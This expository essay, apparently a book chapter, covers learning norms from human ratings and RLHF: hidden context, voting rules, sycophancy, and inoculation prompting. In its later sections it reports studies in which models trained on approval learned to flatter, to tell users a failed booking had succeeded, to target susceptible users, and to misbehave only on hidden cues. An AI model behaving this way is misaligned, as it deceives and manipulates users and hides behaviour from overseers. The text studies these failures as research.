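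The average is also open to dispute, because it treats one person's 10 as worth ten times another person's 1. If the form asked for numbers, anyone could gain influence by writing a bigger one. But the comparisons leave out information that a developer needs to weigh these losses at all.

### Hidden context

In this example, the hidden context is that the rater uses a wheelchair. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines context as hidden when the reward model doesn't receive it as an input, even if the collector recorded it. So a rater's circumstances remain hidden if the collector stores them but trains the model only on the scene and the choice.

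Their definition covers differences between people, raters following different instructions, facts that the rater can see and the learner cannot, and one person's passing errors. In their example, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on all customers' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

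Disagreement doesn't always distort the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the reward model normally ranks the options by their average value. The lift example breaks this condition because people differ far more about taking the lift than about yielding. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

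### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks options by their Borda count rather than their average value. The Borda count is a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. An option's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another option, averaged over the other options.

Suppose 60 people rank the options, from best to worst, as taking the lift, asking and yielding, while 40 rank them as asking, yielding and taking the lift.

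| Option | Share preferring it to taking the lift | To asking | To yielding | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the lift | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Asking | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| Yielding | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these shares gives asking the highest score, 0.31, compared with 0 for taking the lift and −1.24 for yielding. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of people would rather the robot asked than took the lift, but only 40% do.

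One score per option cannot reproduce all three percentages, so the best fit instead makes each option's *average* predicted win rate equal its average actual win rate. A higher score raises an option's predicted win rate against every rival, so the scores must rank the options in the same order as their Borda counts. This result holds exactly only if developers have unlimited comparisons, compare every pair equally often and let the reward model give any option any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics back through Bradley and Terry to Zermelo, so Siththaranjan and colleagues' contribution was to apply it to hidden context and RLHF.

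The Borda count tends to favour an option that nearly everyone finds acceptable over one that some love and others hate. That seems reasonable for choosing a norm for a shared lift, though Halpern and colleagues report the classic complaint that the method favours bland options. It also gives little extra weight to strong feelings. This hurts the wheelchair users, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

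The winner also depends on which losing options the developer includes. Without yielding, taking the lift beats asking by 60 to 40. If the developer then adds a clumsier wording of the robot's question, which everybody likes slightly less than the original, the numbers become those in the table, with the clumsy question in place of yielding. Asking now wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about the lift. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger for language models, which generate many paraphrases of the same answer.

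People can also exploit the rule by lying about their second choice. If the 60 who want the robot to take the lift falsely rank asking below yielding, taking the lift now wins with a Borda count of 0.60, against 0.50 for yielding and 0.40 for asking.

Many developers replace each split vote with the majority's answer before they fit the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this switches the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts how many rivals an option beats by majority. Taking the lift beats both of its rivals, so it now wins. In this example, a step that an engineer might regard as cleaning the data determines what the robot does.

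### A range of scores for each option

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy, distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each option. In the simpler version, an option has a mean score μ and a spread σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The other version, which they call categorical, assigns probabilities to a row of evenly spaced scores. A wide range marks an option that people judge differently for reasons the reward model doesn't have. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not make it narrow.

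They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, the dataset whose labels Wu later swapped, because it mixes two questions. In half of the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half they chose the more harmless one. The reward model does not learn which question a rater was answering. They then gave it pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often its scores matched raters' choices on ordinary requests.

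| Reward model | Comparisons used | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

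Predicting a range by itself slightly raised the jailbreak rates. The improvement came from the cautious models, which score each answer near the bottom of its range, at the point with only 1% of the probability below it. When one group of raters found a harmful answer helpful and another would have found it harmful, the answer has a wide range, so its cautious score is low. The best cautious model roughly halved the standard model's jailbreak rate but was two percentage points less accurate. The researchers tested only the reward models' scores, so the figures don't show how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave.

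Developers can also use the method to look for signs of hidden context. The researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible text explains. For the mean-and-spread model, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 on the mixture. But the categorical model got only 0.63 on the same helpfulness comparisons, so a developer would learn little from a single r² without another to compare it with.

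The method has less information in the lift example. A 70% vote for taking the lift means the fraction inside Φ is about 0.52, which fits a gap of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1 as well as a gap of 5.2 with a spread of 10. The formula also adds the two spreads together, so we can't tell from this vote whether taking the lift or yielding is the divisive option. Comparisons with other behaviours would help settle that. But no normal curve could represent these raters properly, because one with 70% of people above zero has a positive mean, while the raters' true average is −2.3.

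More recent work examines how judgements are distributed across the range. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) studies datasets in which several people judged the same material, and finds that their judgements often form separate clusters. Its reward model can predict a distribution with several peaks, and does so more often where people disagree more. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) likewise trains on four datasets with several judgements per comparison, which let a developer measure a split in opinion directly.

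A split vote can also arise without opposed groups. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in comparisons reflects lasting differences between people, answers that people can't give when forced to choose, or both. If 40 people want the robot to take the lift and 60 don't care but have to pick something, a random split of the 60 also produces a vote of 70 to 30, but nobody in that building would be stranded. A "no preference" button would distinguish the two cases.

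### What 1,500 people asked for

A comparison doesn't show why people disagree. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) looked for reasons in the PRISM survey, where 1,500 people in 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI model should always behave. A researcher sorted the answers into categories of values.

Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, and no other value reached 25%. People who explained what they meant by truth often meant different things. Some wanted expert consensus with sources, some wanted all sides so that they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular claims that they believed others were suppressing. A reward model that raises a single score for "truthful" answers has to favour one of these meanings.

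Other requests conflicted. Of the 229 people who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, meaning limits on what the model will say, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them. Many respondents also attached conditions that people cannot express by choosing between two answers, such as wanting a model never to sound human "unless otherwise asked".

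The survey is better evidence that people's answers varied than that people disagreed. Someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted, and the question prompted people to describe different behaviour for different contexts. Two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The respondents were all English-speaking online workers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that RLHF fails to capture what people want, but they did not fit a reward model to test this.

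Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also distinguish preferences from values, which include people's moral commitments. In their view, values rank above preferences, and RLHF cannot preserve that ranking because it combines a rater's taste in style and moral objections into the same reward. They cite a proposal by Kirk and colleagues, "personalisation within bounds", which would let people adjust a model to their liking within certain community rules. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale themselves recommend that companies consider adapting models to different sets of values.

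Personalisation works well for how chatty the lift robot should be, since the robot can keep a setting for each person. It doesn't work for deciding who gets the lift, because the person waiting for the mail and the person in the wheelchair need different things from the same robot at the same moment. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that AI systems increasingly take actions that affect more than one person. For those actions, the bounds mostly determine what the system does, and the community still has to agree on them.

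### Is a norm an aggregate of preferences?

One answer is that the developer asked the wrong question. The seventy stair users reported what suited them. If the developer had asked how a delivery robot should treat someone who needs the lift, many might have said that it should yield, which would have removed much of the conflict.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use this distinction to argue against making combined preferences the target of training. They point out that raters in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than saying what they would enjoy. These judgements are evidence about a standard. They argue that the target should be the standard that suits the system's social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate what the role requires. A self-driving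 car and a chatbot would therefore follow different standards.

On this view, counting all raters equally is sometimes a poor way to read the evidence. If most raters don't notice a kind of demeaning remark, the majority will wrongly judge it harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a developer might choose raters from the people most exposed to the harm, or give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. In the lift example, the developer could ask mainly wheelchair users whether a policy shuts them out.

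The main theoretical argument for aggregation comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system choose consistently under risk, according to the axioms of expected utility, and that they share the same beliefs. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one outcome to another, the system does too. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

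U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the premises of Harsanyi's argument. People may find some options impossible to rank, and comparing one person's gain with another's loss requires a moral judgement that utility theory doesn't supply. Even someone who accepts the argument has little reason to defend ordinary RLHF with it. The lift robot would yield if it maximised Harsanyi's sum with equal weights, but it would take the lift if it maximised the fitted reward model.

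Defenders of aggregation also have a more practical argument. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that Conitzer and colleagues hold that disagreement will never disappear, and that developers should therefore choose a principled way of combining views instead of looking for one true preference. Negotiation still requires combining views. Halpern and colleagues observe that a written constitution for an AI model is itself made by combining people's preferences about principles, and that someone still has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

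Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipate the worry that people won't agree. They expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. They also suggest that developers could use standards that people *would* agree to, or let each group run its own system where this doesn't harm anyone else. But somebody has to guess what people would agree to, and separate systems don't help people who share a space, such as a lift.

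The two sides partly agree, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want to use social choice, the theory of collective decisions, to work out agreements. Their strongest point for teaching norms is about which questions to ask, because counting what suits each person gives no evidence that people demand anything of each other. The defenders are right that even well-phrased questions will get conflicting answers, which a developer must combine by some rule.

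### When the community approves of something wrong

No voting rule helps if nearly everyone approves of a bad norm. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Within 15 hours it was calling feminism a cult, and Microsoft withdrew it the same day. Olson does not consider filtering out the worst messages enough, because whether the chatbot learned good norms would still depend on luck.

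The guard rails he proposes separate what this population thinks the robot should do from what it actually should do, two questions that a reward model merges. An abusive message is evidence only about what the population thinks. A convention, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, depends entirely on the community's opinion. For a moral norm, the learner should check what people say against fixed principles, such as one against harming others. He thinks careful initial training is not enough, because anyone could later feed the machine millions of examples that override it. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, builds this separation into a system that learns a population's norms from what its members say and uses a moral reasoner to decide which to adopt.

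The earlier paper proposes testing a learner by training it on correct judgements and then on the same judgements reversed. The learner should change its verdict on clothes at a meeting, but not on hitting someone with a bat. The test would show whether a learner resists corruption, but somebody first has to sort the norms into moral and conventional ones. The seventy stair users may vote away the norm of giving way to a wheelchair user if it is a convention, but not if it is a moral norm.

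Olson considers the objection that fixed principles merely give the people who write them more authority than everyone else who teaches the machine. He replies that the principles should be so abstract that they depend little on any one society's outlook. This makes them easier to accept, but people can still disagree about how to apply them. Nearly everyone agrees that a robot should not harm people, but they can disagree about whether making someone wait ten minutes for a lift is harm. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025), which also argues for setting axioms in advance, gives the example of transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z. People widely accept this axiom partly because it doesn't rule out any particular way of treating people.

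Fixing a principle also has a drawback, because it gives every rival norm a prior of zero, which no number of ratings can change. A constraint that protects the thirty wheelchair users from a majority also prevents ratings from correcting any mistakes in it. This is a good reason to have few fixed constraints and to publish them, so that people can challenge them in other ways. The residents of a 100-person building could negotiate the constraints themselves, but for widely used chatbots the companies largely decide, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe as "private, unaccountable sovereignty". They want regulators to oversee those decisions and the public to take part in them.

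## Training on approval: what else the learner picks up

Suppose the residents of the building have agreed on their rules, and every rater applies them with care. The robot still receives only the raters' approval, not the rules themselves. Training moves it towards whatever earns more approval, including behaviour no rater meant to reward.

### The case for learning from approval

People learn many of their norms from other people's reactions. A child notices a frown or an awkward silence long before anyone explains the rule, and often nobody could explain it. Some researchers in machine ethics want machines to have a similar sensitivity. The machine would treat signs of displeasure as an error to reduce, where the error is the gap between what it did and what the people around it wanted. It could then pick up local norms wherever it worked and keep up when they changed, without designers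 loading in a list of values.

Supporters of the idea concede that conformity can also spread bad conduct, as Twitter users showed with the chatbot Tay. Disapproval can also fall without conduct improving. The robot can learn to yield, as people intended, but it can also learn to flatter the person it is about to delay, conceal the delay, or behave badly only towards people who never complain. All three also reduce the error, and researchers have seen language models trained on approval learn versions of each.

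### How a slight bias becomes a habit

Flattery is the best documented of the three. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots tended to confirm their users' beliefs, and suggested that this was partly because raters liked agreement. Most of the evidence at that time was observational. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the mechanism mathematically for the case where a user holds a false belief and the chatbot either endorses or corrects it.

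Suppose a tenant tells the building's chatbot that urgent mail has priority in the lift, which contradicts the house rules. Of 100 raters, 55 prefer the answer that agrees with him, perhaps because it sounds friendlier. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this split into a score gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.20, in favour of agreeing. Training then shifts the chatbot's answers by the same exp(k × score) rule as in the lift vote, where a larger k means harder training.

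| Strength of training (k) | Agrees, if it began at 30% | Agrees, if it began at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 34% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 96% | 36% |

Every row uses the same raters. They were almost evenly split, yet hard training produces a chatbot that nearly always tells the tenant he is right.

For a single prompt, the formula in the paper is

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

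Here p is the share of answers that agreed before training, m₁ is the average of exp(k × score) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the corrections, and Z is the average over all answers. With p at 0.3 and k at 5, the change is 0.24, so agreement rises from 30% to 54%. The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the model agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost always agrees or almost always corrects. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident of its facts, whatever the user thinks, is largely unaffected. The last column of the table supports this for mild training, but strong enough training changes even a confident model's answers.

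Because the formula uses averages, stronger training can also reverse the direction of the change in agreement. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is particularly charming, scores 3. Corrections score higher on average. With k at 0.5, agreement falls from 30% to 26%, and a developer who checked at that point would think the ratings were fixing the problem. But with k at 2, the rare charming answers dominate and agreement rises to 71%.

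A developer can get the same effect without further training by generating several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, a chatbot that agreed 30% of the time would agree 76% of the time if it showed the highest-scoring of four answers.

The paper's experiments cover several models and datasets, some with bias that the researchers deliberately added. On a substantial share of prompts, the reward was higher for agreeing than for not agreeing, and the size and sign of this difference predicted which way behaviour drifted.

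Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which subtracts a penalty from the score of agreeing answers. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising above its level before training. In the tenant's case that penalty is 0.20, and the chatbot goes back to agreeing 30% of the time. The penalty doesn't reduce that original 30%. It also requires knowing which users are mistaken, which is easy when the claim is about house rules and much harder when a user claims he behaved well.

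### The update OpenAI withdrew

A version of this happened with ChatGPT in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using it each week. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April. Users soon found that the updated model flattered them. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and the next day it started to restore the earlier version.

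OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It later gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

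A small calculation shows why nobody had to reward flattery any more generously for this to happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, and users' thumbs score it 1.5 points below. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the weights are equal, flattery leads by 0.25. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its own.)

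OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users liked it. But the reactions OpenAI counts in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so the test partly measured the same approval that the model had been trained on. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users' response was positive.

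OpenAI changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment, so the episode can't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It is stronger evidence about testing, because measuring users' approval could not reveal that the model was seeking approval too much.

OpenAI promised to include sycophancy in its pre-release evaluations and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It has kept thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal in principle, reasonably arguing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

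### Advice about a quarrel

Most work on sycophancy tests whether a model will agree with a false claim. A more relevant case for norms is a user who has treated someone badly and asks whether he was right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this case in eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others.

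They first measured how often the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, although the community had ruled that these posters were. On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as deceiving someone or forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

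The article's headline is that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do. The 49% seems to mean percentage points, because the charts show differences from the human rate and the simple average of 48, 51 and 47 is close to 49. If so, the models endorsed users in roughly 87% of the ordinary requests, more than twice the human rate.

The percentages leave out answers that took no clear position. The median model gave a verdict on only 885 of the ordinary requests and 1,432 of the harmful statements, so an endorsement rate of 47% corresponds to about one in ten of all the harmful statements. Including the neutral answers makes the models look better, but perhaps not by much, since the researchers found that people often read a neutral answer as support. The Reddit comparison also favours the humans, because the team selected posts on which the community had already condemned the poster.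 Other human baselines gave similar results.

In three experiments, Cheng and colleagues then compared people who received a sycophantic answer with people who received a disapproving one. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns of live chat. The table shows how much the sycophantic answer changed their ratings on a seven-point scale.

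| Experiment | Participants | "I was in the right" | Willingness to repair things | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dilemma, varying source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person. After disapproving advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. Those who received sycophantic advice were more willing to return to the same adviser. They also trusted the AI more in the two experiments that compared trust in it.

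Training would use the ratings in the last column of the table. People gave higher ratings to the answer that made them less likely to apologise, and they often described it as objective or fair. They rated the answers right after reading them, before they could have learned how the quarrel turned out. The other party to the quarrel gave no ratings. Norms about apology exist largely for that person's benefit, so a developer who collects ratings only from users is asking only the people the norm restrains. A delivery robot rated only by the people waiting for their mail would have the same gap in its training.

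Using a neutral, machine-like tone did not weaken the effect on people's judgement of their own conduct, and neither did telling them that the answer came from an AI. People trusted the AI less than a supposed human adviser but changed their minds just as much.

The experiments had no group that received no advice, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. They recorded letters and intentions, not whether anyone made up with a friend. All the participants lived in the United States. The models include GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are well behind the assistants of late 2026, so the endorsement rates may be out of date, though people probably still like agreement.

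### Training on the users themselves

Developers have good reason to train on user feedback, since it is free and reflects what customers enjoy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what this can lead to when some users reward the wrong things. They used language models to simulate the users because running the experiment on real people would have been unethical.

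The learner was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In each round it held many conversations, the simulated users scored them, and the researchers trained it towards the best-scoring sixteenth and away from the worst. The conversations covered four settings: talking about a personal problem such as gambling, asking whether to try something risky, booking a ticket, and discussing politics.

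The team first assumed that every user was susceptible, meaning they would reward a harmful answer. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging people's harmful habits, leaving out the drawbacks of risky choices and agreeing with extreme political views. In the booking setting, where the tool always failed and users couldn't see the error, it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

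The team then made only some users susceptible in conversations about personal problems. Even when these users were 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sound advice. A small minority can have this effect because a model that can tell which users are susceptible can behave badly towards them without losing approval from the other 98%.

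How well the model can recognise susceptible users therefore matters a great deal. In one follow-up experiment, half the users were susceptible, but both kinds of user opened the conversation identically, so the model had to tell them apart from later turns. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. In another experiment, the only visible difference was whether a user liked red or blue. The model learned to treat a preference for red as the sign of a susceptible user, and did so faster than when user descriptions mentioned gullibility. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful.

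The result resembles the norm "don't encourage gambling, except among people who would thank you for it", and no community would accept that exception. Williams and colleagues point out that this danger is smaller with paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the particular rater who will score it. It can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the learner's scores on standard safety tests but hardly reduced harmful behaviour. Having a second language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking setting, the learner stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of making one. The second model was worse at spotting this, even though it could see that the booking had failed and had instructions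 to treat hiding the failure as deception.

These simulations show that such behaviour can emerge, but they don't measure how often it does. The researchers describe parts of the set-up as unrealistic, including a booking tool that never works and risky choices that always turn out well. Real users may also be better than simulated ones at noticing that they have no ticket.

### What the ratings didn't cause

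A chatbot may side with its users even before anyone rates it. In the political setting, the model's agreement with users was already high before Williams and colleagues trained it, and their training raised it further. They consider it unclear how much of the sycophancy in language models comes from training on feedback and how much from the text that models first learn from. The model's initial agreement with users can't settle this, because Meta had already trained it to follow instructions and behave safely.

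The formula from Shapira and colleagues can be used to separate the effect of earlier training from the effect of ratings. In the tenant's case, with k at 5, the chatbot ended up agreeing 54% of the time, with 30 percentage points coming from its earlier training and 24 from the ratings. A developer can measure both parts by giving the model the same prompts before and after training on ratings. Cheng and colleagues could not do this because they tested finished products, which already combined both effects.

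How much a model flatters can depend on its system prompt and its memory of the user, as well as on the ratings it was trained on. OpenAI reduced much of the harm on that Sunday night by editing the system prompt, without retraining the model. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

### Telling the learner that it is only an exercise

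Instructions can also change what a model learns *during* training. Developers usually try to improve a flawed training signal, but in *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) left it flawed and changed the instructions to match. If the examples show unwanted behaviour, the instruction asks for that behaviour. The developer removes the instruction after training.

One of their four tests concerned sycophancy. They trained Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a solution and the model praised it and then worked through the problem. Because the user was always right, the examples fitted both "confirm correct answers" and "confirm the user's answers", and a model trained on them in the ordinary way learned to confirm wrong answers too. When they told the model in its training instructions that the user was correct, it later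 confirmed fewer wrong answers, both on these problems and on other kinds, and lost only a little skill on the original task.

This kind of instruction provides another explanation for the behaviour. Suppose an engineer is timing the lift robot's motors and rewards it for driving past people who are waiting. Her ratings alone fit the norm "mail comes before people". If she adds the note "this is a speed test, ignore the queue", they also fit "do what the test requires", so the robot has less reason to conclude anything about queues.

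Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, give much the same account of why the method works. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" was included during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They argue that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general habits less.

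The effect extends to conduct. Earlier research had found that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, can start to misbehave in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced it in three datasets by adding a single sentence to the training examples that described the assistant as malicious, though the models still picked up the narrow behaviour. In the insecure-code case, a similar-looking instruction that didn't mention any fault had no such benefit, so the benefit depends on the sentence's meaning.

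The method is sensitive to wording. In the arithmetic test, telling the model to "behave as if" the solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing instructions that already bring out the unwanted behaviour strongly before training. In four of the five cases they checked, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it later protected the model, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. It didn't predict protection in the fifth case, where the model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. In both papers the models learned by copying examples rather than from reward, so the results apply to training on ratings only by analogy.

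A more serious limit is that the behaviour may still be there. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested inoculated models with prompts that resembled the training instruction. The models showed no problem on standard questions but misbehaved on these prompts, even when the new wording was harmless or meant the opposite of the instruction. A robot trained this way might push past a queue after seeing the words "this is not a speed test" on a sign.

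Mixing good examples in with the bad ones had a similar result. When 20% of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful answers, it gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions. When the researchers asked it to answer the same questions in a code-like format, the figure was 22.3%. A developer who ran only the standard questions would have concluded that the good examples had prevented the misalignment.

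Dubiński and colleagues still think these methods can be worth using, because they lower the rate of bad behaviour overall, including when the cue is present. Inoculated models also did better when they trained on answers they had written themselves or on examples that included reasoning. This is encouraging for Anthropic, which has used inoculation when training its own models with reinforcement learning, because that training probably has both features.

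*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a further step on three open models. The developer collects the inoculated model's answers without the training instruction, then trains the model to give the same answers with the instruction present. This targets the cue directly, but the developer has to know what the cue is. She knows it when it is an instruction she wrote herself, but with thousands of ratings it could be anything the approving users had in common, even a favourite colour.

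## Adding instructions, corrections and explanations

An engineer who tells the lift robot that it is taking part in a speed test gives it information that her ratings don't. Teachers can go much further by naming the act they wanted, changing part of what the robot did, answering its questions or giving their reasons. Each of these clarifies something that a rating leaves unclear.

### What a rating leaves open

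Suppose the robot refuses to yield to a wheelchair user and she presses a disapproval button. That rules out one of its four options. If the robot learns from disapproval alone, it may have to fail twice more before it finds the right one, and a robot with twenty options may have to fail eighteen more times. An instruction such as "let me go first" identifies the right action however many options there are.

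Norms themselves have this asymmetry. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) point out that a prescription tells people what to do, while a prohibition only removes a possibility. They showed 80 people pictures of scenes such as a library or a restaurant and had them type norms for each. Those who listed prohibitions produced about 1.5 fewer per scene than those who listed prescriptions, but the prohibitions carried over better from one scene to another. Of the ten most common prohibitions for each scene, 46% came up for that scene alone, compared with 87.5% of the prescriptions. If the same holds for robots, telling a robot to yield teaches it more about how to behave in the lift, while scolding it for pushing in is more likely to teach it something that also applies in the lobby.

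In a correction, a person says how the robot should change what it did. For example, "Ask, but from further back" means that the robot should still ask its question, but from a greater distance. A learner can treat this as a preference comparison in which the person supplies the better option, possibly one that no designer thought to include. The correction is also some evidence that the rest of the act was acceptable, though a hurried teacher may have mentioned only the worst fault.

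An answer to a question covers a case that the learner or its designer chose, as with the two questions that separated the three rival norms at the lift. An explanation identifies the feature that matters. Suppose the robot has urgent mail and a resident tells it, "Yield, because she's in a wheelchair." Norm A (yield unless the mail is urgent) fits neither the instruction nor the reason. Norm C (always yield) fits the instruction, but under it the resident would have no reason to mention the wheelchair. Norm B (yield to burdened people) fits both. If each match has a probability of 0.9 and each mismatch 0.1, the likelihoods are 0.01 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.09 for C. With equal priors, B ends up at 0.89, the same as after the two separating questions, but the resident needed only one sentence and nobody had to ask about an empty-handed person.

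### How people teach when they can choose

Chi and Malle, researchers at Brown University, had people teach a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. Participants could instruct the robot or evaluate the actions it proposed. *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023) reports that 89.5% of them used both methods, switching in response to the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its apparent progress. Their conference poster, *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023), adds the teacher's growing trust in the robot as another influence.

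A form that accepts only ratings therefore excludes a method that nearly everyone used. It also leaves no record of when teachers switch between instructions and ratings, which may be informative. If teachers tend to instruct a robot that is struggling and rate one that is doing well, a run of instructions is a sign of disapproval, even when every instruction is polite.

Chi and Malle (2024) report in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners* that taking an active part in teaching a robot can restore and increase people's trust in it. That helps to keep people teaching, but it is a problem if they come to trust a robot that has learned the wrong norm.

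The healthcare study offered people two methods, so it can't show what else they would have done. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) removed that limit in *Teaching is a Process*. They showed 34 people videos of a cleaning robot learning to avoid vases and a robotic arm learning to push a box of medication to a patient. At an early, middle and late stage of each robot's training, people wrote down how they would help it.

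The 204 answers included scores, corrections, demonstrations and plain information, such as a map of the dirt and the furniture. Some people chose to leave the robot alone, either because it had mastered the task or so that it could work things out for itself, so silence can mean "keep trying" as well as "well done". Others gave up on teaching and wanted to change the robot or the room, for example by adding a sensor or having fewer vases.

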